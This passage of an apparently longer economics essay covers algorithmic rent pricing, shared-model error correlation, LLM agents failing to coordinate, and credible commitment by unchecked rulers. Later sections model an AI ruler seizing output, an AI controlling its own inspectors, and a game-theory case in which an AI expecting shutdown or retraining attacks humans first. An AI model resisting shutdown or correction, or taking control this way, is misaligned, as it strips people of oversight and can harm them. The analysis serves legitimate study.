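Economists also disagree about whether sharing data helps tenants. In *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, a model of markets such as rental housing, firms compete harder when they know how full their rivals are. Firms also have less to gain from colluding as their buildings fill up, because a firm with no vacancies can't take its rivals' customers. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) are less favourable to data sharing in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, and say their results support recent antitrust scrutiny of shared algorithms that use competitors' data.

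In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, the harm comes from information that the intermediary withholds from the firms. If competing firms all knew the true state of demand, they would find it harder to keep prices high in a boom. So giving landlords the pooled data directly could have a very different effect from giving it to an adviser that passes on only a recommended rent.

### Petrol stations and algorithms that learn separately

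Prices can also rise without a common adviser if each firm's algorithm learns not to compete. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. When competing stations near each other adopted pricing algorithms, their average margins rose by almost a third, but when only one of them did, its margin didn't change significantly. The increase took about two years to appear, which suggests that the algorithms, or the people using them, gradually learned to avoid price cuts.

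The German study doesn't settle whether a shared supplier was responsible. Harrington and Ortner cite it as evidence about third-party algorithms, while Frick treats it as evidence that algorithms can learn to collude. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that Assad and colleagues had to rely on sudden changes in stations' pricing to infer which ones used algorithms.

Simulations can rule out a shared supplier. In Frick's simulations, two firms with identical costs repeatedly set prices using separate learning algorithms. The algorithms shared no data or decision-making code while they ran, and each received only the market prices and its own profit. After 50,000 rounds, average profits were about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 60%.

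High profits alone don't prove collusion. An algorithm might charge too much simply because it hasn't learned to undercut. So Frick stopped the learning, forced one algorithm to make its most profitable short-term price change for one round, and watched how both algorithms responded. In 36% of these tests, the resulting punishment cost the firm more than it had gained, so a rational firm would have had no reason to undercut the high price. In most of the others, the change was profitable, but usually only slightly.

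Earlier simulations with a simpler method needed about a million rounds, which would take more than a century at one price change an hour. Frick's algorithms would need about six years at that rate. That is still longer than the German stations took, and Frick's market had only two firms and constant demand. The result also depends on the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found that lasting high prices were rare with a family of simpler algorithms and appeared mainly when a few sellers used the same one.

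### RealPage and the law

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. It proposed a settlement with one of them, Greystar, in August 2025 and with RealPage that November. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, the RealPage settlement would bar the company from using competing landlords' non-public information to recommend rents or discussing it at customer meetings, and would require it to remove features that limit price cuts. Sugaya and Wolitzky add that the ban covers data from the previous 12 months, so some older data would still be allowed. Cases brought by state attorneys general were still under way in February 2026, when Calder-Wang and Kim presented their results.

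Private lawsuits over shared pricing software also continue. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) reports that on July 29, 2026, a federal appeals court revived a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City and their software supplier, Cendyn. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program that pooled it with their competitors' data. The ruling doesn't establish that the hotels fixed prices.

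Lawmakers have begun to target the software directly. Harrington and Ortner mention a US Senate bill that would limit how such companies use data, and restrictions that several American cities have adopted for housing. In October 2025, New York and California also enacted laws on shared pricing algorithms, and New York's applies specifically to rents.

American price-fixing law depends largely on whether firms made an agreement, a test that is hard to apply when each firm deals only with a software company. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, argues that existing law is inadequate, partly because a developer might have reason to recommend high prices without its customers' support or even their knowledge. Harrington also criticises some proposed remedies for ignoring the benefits of responsive pricing, and doubts that they would prevent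 the harm.

Limits on data have two gaps. A developer that lost access to competitors' current data could still use public prices and older records to aim for joint profit. The limits also wouldn't affect algorithms like Frick's, which never had private data about their competitors. Regulators who could inspect the software might instead check whether it estimates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent, or how many tenants all the landlords using it would lose if they raised rents together.

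## Errors when everyone depends on one decision-maker or one model

A shared adviser can do harm even if it has no interest in raising prices, because everyone who follows it repeats its mistakes. Independent decision-makers also make mistakes, but often different ones, so one may approve a good idea that another rejected. Whether a single AI would decide better than many separate people or firms depends on how accurate each is, how similar their errors are, and whose approval a decision needs.

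### Who may approve a project

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing evaluators who sometimes make mistakes. In a polyarchy, such as a market, any evaluator can approve a project alone, so an inventor rejected by one firm can try another. In a hierarchy, such as a bureaucracy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it.

If each of two independent evaluators approves a project with probability $p$, a polyarchy approves it with probability $1 - (1 - p)^2$ and a hierarchy with probability $p^2$. The polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that require a minimum number of votes.

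Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 100 projects, half of them good, when each bad project loses 1.

| Who must approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net gain if a good project earns 1 | Net gain if a good project earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 30% | 25 | 65 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 22.5 | 70.5 |
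| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 27.5 | 59.5 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 34 | 78.8 |
| Any of these, with identical copies | 80% | 30% | 25 | 65 |

Whether a project should need approval from both evaluators or just one depends on the projects they disagree on, which are 32% of the good projects and 42% of the bad ones. If good projects earn 1, these disputed projects lose money on average, so both evaluators should have to agree. If good projects earn 2, the disputed projects are worth approving, so one evaluator's approval should be enough.

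The last row assumes that the evaluators always reach the same judgement. A second opinion from a copy then adds no information under any voting rule.

A single evaluator can still do better than a committee if it is accurate enough. In the first case, one that approved 95% of good projects and 10% of bad ones would gain 42.5, more than three or even seven of the weaker evaluators would gain by majority vote. Nine of them would gain slightly more, about 44. But extra reviews cost money, and if each cost more than about 5% of what a good project earns, one weak evaluator would do better than two or three in the same case.

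Evaluators may also change their standards to suit the system. In an earlier version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) found that firms in a polyarchy should be stricter, because nobody will recheck their approvals and other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see. In one example with this adjustment, the polyarchy earned more than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the projects were good. With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favoured the hierarchy, so neither system is better in general.

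### Different models with similar errors

An organisation might try to get independent judgements by asking models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

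independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation one added, they would never be worth more than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality were predicted to be right 94% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel, but a user would have to know in advance which model that was. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier, and people often disagree about such sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

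*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

Shared errors may become more common as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. In the project example, if three evaluators shared one judgement on 39% of projects and judged the rest independently, their majority vote would gain 30.5, compared with 34 for fully independent evaluators and 25 for one evaluator. A mixed panel can therefore be worth having, though it adds less than the number of evaluators suggests.

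### How a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

An algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

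If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get an independent opinion and might find an excellent candidate the algorithm had missed.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and only the best is any use. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's error models, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such mistake multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for a human evaluator and by 0.45 for the algorithm. The human then ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time.

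| Who uses the algorithm | Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One firm | 46.5% with it, 43.0% without it | 89.5% |
| Both firms | 43.9% | 87.7% |

Each of the two firms does better using the hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and end up worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the algorithm to the new road in Braess's paradox, which makes every driver's trip longer. A sole decision-maker hiring for both firms would use the algorithm for one and a human evaluator for the other.

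Their general theorem has two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm will then prefer its own evaluator unless the algorithm is noticeably more accurate. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm's ranking was less accurate.

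Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. A firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival stopped using the algorithm, so both firms would gain if neither used it. This remains true if the algorithm improves very slightly, which is enough to make each firm strictly prefer it.

A shared algorithm can be harmful only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm does better with its own evaluator, and above it, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which total welfare falls by about 4%. Under one standard model of error, sharing a ranking makes no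 difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

The loss also has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the price of anarchy in such a market is at most 2, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This means that equilibrium yields at least half the best possible total value. In equilibrium, an earlier firm may already have hired some of the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement, so their value isn't lost. The rest are still available to firms that could switch to the advice they would have used in that arrangement. At least one of these two groups accounts for half or more of the best arrangement's total value.

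The bound requires every source of advice to be at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A shared algorithm that systematically prefers worse candidates can therefore do much more harm than one that is only imprecise.

Critics of shared algorithms often worry that if one employer rejects someone, all of them will. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at the first firm may well get the job at the second. This reply doesn't apply to lenders that refuse everyone below a fixed score, because the number of loans can change.

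### One warning to fifty drivers

Agents that share a model can also fail by reacting identically to the same news. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each road took 20 + 80$x$ minutes, where $x$ was the share of agents on it. An even split is the best outcome, giving everyone a 60-minute trip, and unlike the best split on Pigou's two roads, it is also an equilibrium.

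| Daily message to every agent | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning, so the congestion moved with them. With the tip and warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road while the other was almost empty. In most of the reasons they gave, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by being the only one to switch, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

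The price of anarchy in this game is therefore 1, and all of the extra 35 minutes came from the agents' failure to reach equilibrium. Trips were shorter when only some agents received the tip and warning. In groups of 20, the average trip took 95 minutes when every agent received the tip and warning, 71 when every agent received yesterday's travel times, and 65 when five received the tip and warning and the other 15 received the travel times.

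Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes whether they received the travel times or the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen roads by coin toss. Some people regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, so the two habits roughly balanced. Among 100 agents who received the warning in groups of the same size, 98 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the people earned a bonus for short trips and played at a different time from the agents.

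When 15 agents and five people shared the roads, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. If the agents had been driving for customers, those customers would have done better choosing their own routes.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though it made both more likely to avoid the recommended road. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, trips with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, averaged about 90 minutes with or without the warning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

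### A shared model without a shared decision

The companion study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, shows the same weakness at two stages of a task. Agents had to complete jobs on either of two servers. One had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. Only one agent had to try that server for the group to find out that it was working again.

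Luna and Haiku 5.5 agents chose the recovered server in none of 1,152 decisions when the instructions didn't mention that it might recover. After the researchers added 69 words explaining this and put a timestamp on each server's report, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried it at once, which was far more exploration than Haiku's groups needed.

In the next problem, described in the opening section, nine agents shared two servers with capacity for eight jobs. The recovered server could complete six jobs, and the other could complete two. After seeing a record of a successful request, all nine Haiku agents chose the recovered server, although an agent that chose the other server alone would certainly have succeeded. Telling the agents how many others were competing did not help.

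The nine agents could complete at most 7.4 jobs on average by randomising, but eight every time under a central decision-maker. The researchers suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one by one and tracks the remaining capacity, much like the single coordinator in *Worse Together*.

People without a shared plan may still choose different options because they think differently. Agents that share a model can lose this variety and still have no plan to coordinate their choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes similar results from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while people adapted. In its own freight market, AI agents strongly favoured the same options on the first day, but whether they continued depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

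### Errors that cannot be undone

The crowding in the server experiment caused no loss when the agents had one more round, because the rejected jobs could finish then. Uniform behaviour is much more dangerous when agents cannot try again.

Suppose ten regions could adopt a new farming method that will be in use for up to 20 years. The method has an 80% chance of raising each region's output by 1 unit a year and a 20% chance of lowering each region's output by 3 units a year. The result becomes clear after one year. The table compares the expected total gain from adopting the method everywhere at once with the expected total gain from trying it in one region first.

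| | Adopt everywhere now | Try one region first |
|---|---|---|
| Regions can go back after a year | 154 | 152.2 |
| Regions can never go back | 40 | 140.8 |

If the regions can reverse the decision, a trial is slightly worse because it delays a method that will probably work. If they can't, the trial more than triples the expected gain, because nine regions avoid a 20-year mistake if the method fails.

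Ten regions advised by copies of one model might all adopt the method or all reject it, and either way nobody could compare results. Ten independent regions would be more likely to differ, but each would prefer another to go first. In the irreversible case, the region that tries the method expects to gain 4, while one that waits for the result expects to gain 15.2.

A central decision-maker could solve this by choosing the trial region at random and compensating it out of the other regions' gains. It could also test several methods at once and leave some regions unchanged for comparison. The results would come from real harvests, so they could expose an error that every available model shared.

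A central decision-maker could also vary its own judgement. Researchers have found that many equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes, so using different models in different places needn't reduce average accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan say that a single decision-maker could combine many algorithms into one that performs at least as well as using them separately, though they aren't sure this is practical. They also warn that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of job candidate over those whose performance is harder to predict but who might turn out to be better. To avoid this, a central decision-maker would have to deliberately choose some of the less predictable candidates and accept worse results at first.

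But someone has to decide to run these trials, and the quality of central decisions may be erratic. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A few bad years may not matter if later managers can repair the damage, but one bad appointment could cause a permanent loss.

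Trials also can't help with a harm that spreads beyond the trial region, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. The best protection in such cases is to require more independent approvals, which is one argument for institutional vetoes. Suppose that in the project example a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 10, and that every evaluator must approve a project before it goes ahead. Over the 100 projects, a single evaluator would lose 110, two independent evaluators would lose 13, and three would gain about 12. Three identical copies of one evaluator would still lose 110.

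## Promises that an unchecked decision-maker cannot make credible

Vetoes can help even a decision-maker that never makes mistakes, because they can make its promises credible. People who invest with, lend to or fight for a ruler rely on promises about what will happen afterwards. They have little reason to believe those promises if the ruler will be free to break them and will gain by doing so. A ruler with unlimited power may therefore end up with less than one whose power is limited.

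### A crop that the ruler can seize

Suppose a person can spend 40 on planting a crop that will be worth 100. A ruler, human or AI, can take as much of the harvest as it likes, and once the crop is ripe it does best by taking everything. The person expects this and doesn't plant, so neither gains anything. If the ruler could take no more than 50, the person would plant and gain 10, and the ruler would get 50. The ruler would therefore promise to take only 50, but the person has no reason to believe the promise because the ruler lacks commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to an action it may later prefer not to take.

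A ruler that cannot bind itself to a promise can still have reason to keep it if the situation repeats. Suppose the person can plant every year, and will stop for good if the ruler ever takes more than 50. Let δ be the ruler's discount factor, which is the weight it gives next year's income relative to this year's. Keeping the promise is worth 50/(1 − δ) to the ruler, and seizing the whole crop once is worth 100. The ruler therefore keeps its promise if δ is at least 0.5.

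Now suppose an AI could farm the land if the person stopped, and would yield the ruler $r$ a year. The ruler keeps its promise only if

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100 + \frac{\delta r}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{50}{100-r}.$$

If the AI would yield 30, the threshold rises to about 0.71. If it would yield 50, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

A less generous promise is easier to believe, because the ruler gives up less by keeping it. The person will plant as long as the ruler leaves them at least 40, enough to cover the cost. The last column of the table shows the most the ruler can credibly leave the person above that cost when δ is 0.9.

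| Yearly yield of the AI replacement | Lowest δ at which the ruler will take only 50 | Person's largest credible gain per year if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 23 |
| 50 | None below 1 | 5 |
| 60 | None | None |

The promise becomes less credible only because the AI would take the person's place. If the AI farmed other land, the ruler would get that land's yield whether or not the ruler kept the promise, and the threshold would stay at 0.5.

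### Why the two sides can't buy their way out

The political Coase theorem applies Coase's argument about bargaining, discussed earlier with the fishing boats, to politics. It holds that whoever has power should agree to efficient policies if bargaining is easy, because the people who gain can compensate those who lose. Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that such bargains fail because no outside authority can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state.

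In the crop example, the person and the ruler may both know that they would be better off if the person paid the ruler 55 a year to give up the power to seize, yet be unable to make that deal. The ruler can take both the money and the crop if it keeps the power, and the person has no reason to keep paying once the ruler gives it up. One large payment in advance would remove the need for later payments, but few people could afford it, and the ruler could seize the savings of anyone who could.

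*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, broadly supports this reasoning. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even if some players had more ways than others or if committing meant redistributing political power.

### A ruler's promises to supporters

Rulers have the same difficulty with their own allies. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models leaders who recruit captains by promising them a share of the revenue after victory. Once in power, a leader needs the captains only when a challenger appears, and so is tempted not to pay them at other times.

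In Myerson's numerical example, taking the periods as years, the ruler collects 90 a year, future income is discounted at 5% a year, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time, and a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year while the leader rules. Paying all 30 leaves the ruler 15 a year, which has a present value of 100 after allowing for the risk of defeat. A ruler who stopped paying would keep all 90 until the next challenger arrived, which has a present value of 360. The captains can foresee this, so they won't fight for a leader who would stop paying them.

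The leader can solve this by gathering the captains in a court that will depose a leader who cheats any one of them. The leader then gains nothing by cheating, so the promise is credible. Just before the first battle, the leader's prospects are worth 50 with such a court, but without one the leader can't recruit anybody and has no prospects.

A court that can only withhold support in the next battle is too weak, because the ruler could still collect the 360 before then. Myerson finds that a leader with such a court can't raise any force against rivals with more than about 16 captains. If challengers came only once in a thousand years on average, his formula would put the limit at about two. Likewise, an AI that never expects to need its supporters again has little to lose by cheating them.

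The court protects only its own members, and the ruler can go on cheating everyone else unless the members object. The members must also control recruitment, because a leader who lost nothing by replacing captains would have no reason to pay the old ones. Myerson accepts that some tyrants, such as Stalin, terrorised their own courtiers, but treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged what they were helping to create. People who help an AI gain control could make the same misjudgement.

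A council that can only give advice would do little to make an unchecked decision-maker's promises credible. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and therefore the means to challenge the leader.

### English kings and their lenders

In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for a year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders had to wait until 1628 for it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses loans like this to explain why English kings found it hard to borrow.

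A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast point out that this often wasn't enough. Kings at war cared more about surviving the year than about their future credit. In the crop example, a ruler who values next year's income at 95% of this year's but has a one-in-three chance of losing power each year has an effective discount factor of 0.63. Kings also turned on lenders they could replace. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale.

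After William and Mary replaced James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the wealthy, including many of the government's lenders. According to North and Weingast, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. They argue that England could not have beaten France without this money, so the limits on the Crown's power at home increased its power abroad.

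Historians and economists have disputed nearly every part of this account. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but find few new legal rules in the settlement. A statute of Edward III had already called for yearly parliaments, and in 1641 Parliament had abolished the royal courts that bypassed the common law. In their view, Parliament gained the ability to enforce existing laws. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, which shares its main title with the paper it criticizes, show that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution.

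Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A higher rate gives an unreliable king more reason to default, so cautious lenders mostly lend less, or for shorter periods. The amount of lending is better evidence, and England had no long-term funded debt before 1693. The war with France explains part of the increase in borrowing, but Cox finds that loans authorised by Parliament still equalled 46% of the Crown's income in 1699–1700, after the war had ended, compared with about 5% under James II.

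Cox also puts more weight on a different check, Parliament's control over the Crown's revenue. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, and then a few years at a time. Early in the new reign, 69% of the Crown's yearly income came from grants that Parliament could let expire, compared with 7% under James. Parliament could threaten to cut off this money to force out ministers, a much less drastic step than deposing a king or leaving an army unpaid.

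Short grants would help in the crop example too. If the person planted four small crops a year, each costing 10 and worth 25, the ruler could seize only 25 before the person stopped planting. The threshold of 0.5 would then apply to each quarter, so a ruler would keep its promise even if it valued next year's income at only 6% of this year's. With an AI replacement that yielded 30 a year, the yearly threshold would be about 0.26 instead of 0.71. But if the replacement yielded 50, smaller crops would make no difference.

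### Hiding ability from a planner

Soviet factory managers who beat their targets could expect higher targets the following year, so many of them produced less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The earlier results on honest reporting assumed a mediator that would stick to its plan, and the ratchet effect arises when a planner can't credibly promise to do so.

Suppose a planner pays 40 a year for 80 machine parts. Making them costs an ordinary worker 40 in effort but costs an able worker only 20, so the able worker gains 20 a year. The able worker could make 100 parts for 40 in effort, and the planner values the extra 20 parts at 40. If the planner offered 61 for 100 parts, the able worker would gain 21 in the first year. But the planner would then know the worker's ability and could demand 100 parts for 40 every year after that, leaving the worker no gain. The able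 worker does better by hiding this ability and making 80 parts every year.

A large first-year bonus would not solve this, because ordinary workers would take it too. If next year counts 90% as much as this year, the bonus would have to leave an able worker about 200 better off to make up for the gains lost in later years. An ordinary worker would need only 70 to make up for the effort of making 100 parts, so ordinary workers would do it for a year, collect the bonus and quit. If the planner instead makes a binding promise to pay 61 for 100 parts every year, able workers accept it, ordinary workers stay with 80 parts, and the planner gains an extra 19 a year from each able worker.

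If an AI could measure ability directly, it could raise a worker's target as soon as the worker improved, so workers would have less reason to learn new skills.

### Promises written in code

An AI might be able to commit in a way that no human ruler can, because people might be able to read its code before they decide whether to trust it, whereas nobody could read James I's intentions.

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Take Nash's dilemma from the opening section, where both players get 1 if both choose the first action and lose 1 if both choose the second. If both submit the same program, which chooses the first action when the other program is an exact copy of itself and the second action otherwise, both get 1. A player who submitted anything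 else would face the second action and lose at least 1, so neither wants to change programs. The players cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

Cooperation that depends on exact copying is fragile, since one extra space in a program's text would end it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

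In the crop example, an AI ruler could publish a program that takes only 50. The person could read it and plant, even if the AI was impatient and could easily replace them. But the AI could also publish a program that takes 59 and leaves the person a gain of 1. Commitment makes a deal possible but doesn't ensure that it is fair, and it can also make threats more believable.

The person must also judge whether the code binds the AI. Planting costs 40 and returns 50 if the AI follows the program, or nothing if it doesn't, so planting is worthwhile only if the code has at least an 80% chance of binding the AI.

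Publishing a program doesn't prove that the AI is running it. Somebody has to inspect the machines, and the inspectors can't be trusted much if the AI controls their equipment or their jobs. Even if they confirm that the right program is running, they may learn little about how the AI will behave. In a modern AI system, a fairly short program runs a network of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and reliably predict what the system will do in a new situation. Ordinary software placed around the AI, such as a payment system that never releases more than half of the proceeds, is easier to check, but it can't stop the AI from sending a robot to the field to take the crop.

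The promise's credibility also depends on who can change the code. If the AI can do it alone, the promise lasts only as long as the AI wants to keep it, so credibility again depends on patience and reputation. If the developer can do it alone, the person has to trust the developer instead. A rule that nobody can change is the firmest commitment, but it preserves any mistakes in the code. The remaining option is to require the consent of someone who would lose if the AI broke its promise, much as the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. An AI that needs such consent is no longer unchecked, though readable code can make the check more effective by showing people what they are agreeing to.

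### Contract and property rights for AIs

People may also have to make credible promises to AIs. An AI that expects people to shut it down, retrain it or take everything it produces has reason to resist them first. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), model this as a choice between attacking and leaving the other side alone. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

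Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that a bare promise to leave AIs alone wouldn't be credible, but that contracts would allow many small trades, and each side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked. With their numbers, peace could be an equilibrium only if trade added at least 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, and mutual attack would still be an equilibrium too. If trade added 3,000, each side should keep the peace only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same.

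The proposal needs courts that both sides obey. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are strong enough to threaten humanity but not sure to win, and such an AI might well prefer a court to a war. An AI that could safely ignore the courts would be like the ruler in the crop example, and its right to own property would not protect anyone else's property. Ownership could even help an AI reach that position by letting it accumulate wealth.

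The gains from trade also preserve peace only while the AI needs people to produce them. Suppose, as before, that trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff. If the AI could get more than 1,000 of its 3,000 without people, attacking would again be its best response to a peaceful humanity.

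## Separation of powers and the leverage of people who are needed

Parliament could hold William III to his promises because he needed its consent to raise money. Economists have modelled how such requirements limit what officials take for themselves, and when the requirements fail to do so. But a ruler who needs nothing from other people has little reason to seek their consent, and AI could greatly reduce what rulers need from them.

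### Setting officials against each other

A constitution states who may decide, but it can't specify the right decision for every situation, so officials have some room to serve themselves. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) argues that elections are the main way to discipline officials but are not enough.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, and its official values next year's income 90% as much as this year's. Voters re-elect the official only if the official keeps no more than $r$ a year. Like the ruler with the crop, the official can take 100 once or keep $r$ every year, which is worth $r/(1 - 0.9)$, or $10r$. Voters therefore have to let the official keep at least 10 a year, because otherwise taking the 100 is worth more.

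Now suppose an executive and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's agreement. If each may keep $r$ a year, either could instead grab the $100 - r$ that the other leaves. To prevent this, voters need

$$10r \ge 100 - r,$$

so they have to allow each body about 9.1 and lose about 18.2 a year in total. Dividing power has made them worse off. The same three economists discuss this danger, a common-pool problem like the one on the overfished lake, in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*.

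Persson and colleagues propose giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests and requiring them to agree. In a simple version, the executive sets the total that officials may take, and the legislature then divides it. The legislature would keep everything for itself, so the executive gains nothing by setting a total above zero. If the executive also dislikes enriching a rival, it sets the total at zero. Persson and colleagues add that a well-designed separation of powers helps voters get information. For example, a legislature that loses money when the executive hides some has a reason to expose what was hidden.

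The legislature could offer the executive half of the 100 in return for its help. If the two bodies dealt with each other only once, the executive would have no reason to believe the offer. But bodies that meet every year, or belong to the same party, might keep the bargain. They would then act as a single ruler, and voters would again have to allow them 10.

Streb and Torrens (2009), in *Making Rules Credible*, find the same weakness in rules on government debt. Governments are tempted to borrow before an election to cut taxes and spend more. Requiring the legislature to approve new debt prevents this only if an opposition party controls the legislature and can check that the executive obeys the budget. A legislature run by the president's party has the same interest in winning the election. Two branches might also lose their independence if both relied on one AI to draft and review the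 budget.

Some recent evidence suggests that checks limit what politicians gain. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) compares the wealth of election winners and runners-up. Winners' assets rose by 16% relative to those of runners-up where other politicians placed only weak checks on them. The difference was not statistically significant where checks were strong, though it may not have been zero.

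### What vetoes cost

Vetoes, like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, block some good decisions along with the bad ones. *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (Gratton and Morelli, 2020) models one politician who proposes reforms and another who can veto them. Competent proposers design good reforms and incompetent ones design bad reforms, but everyone proposes something because doing nothing would look incompetent. A competent veto player can tell good reforms from bad, while an incompetent one can't and chooses whatever is likely to impress voters.

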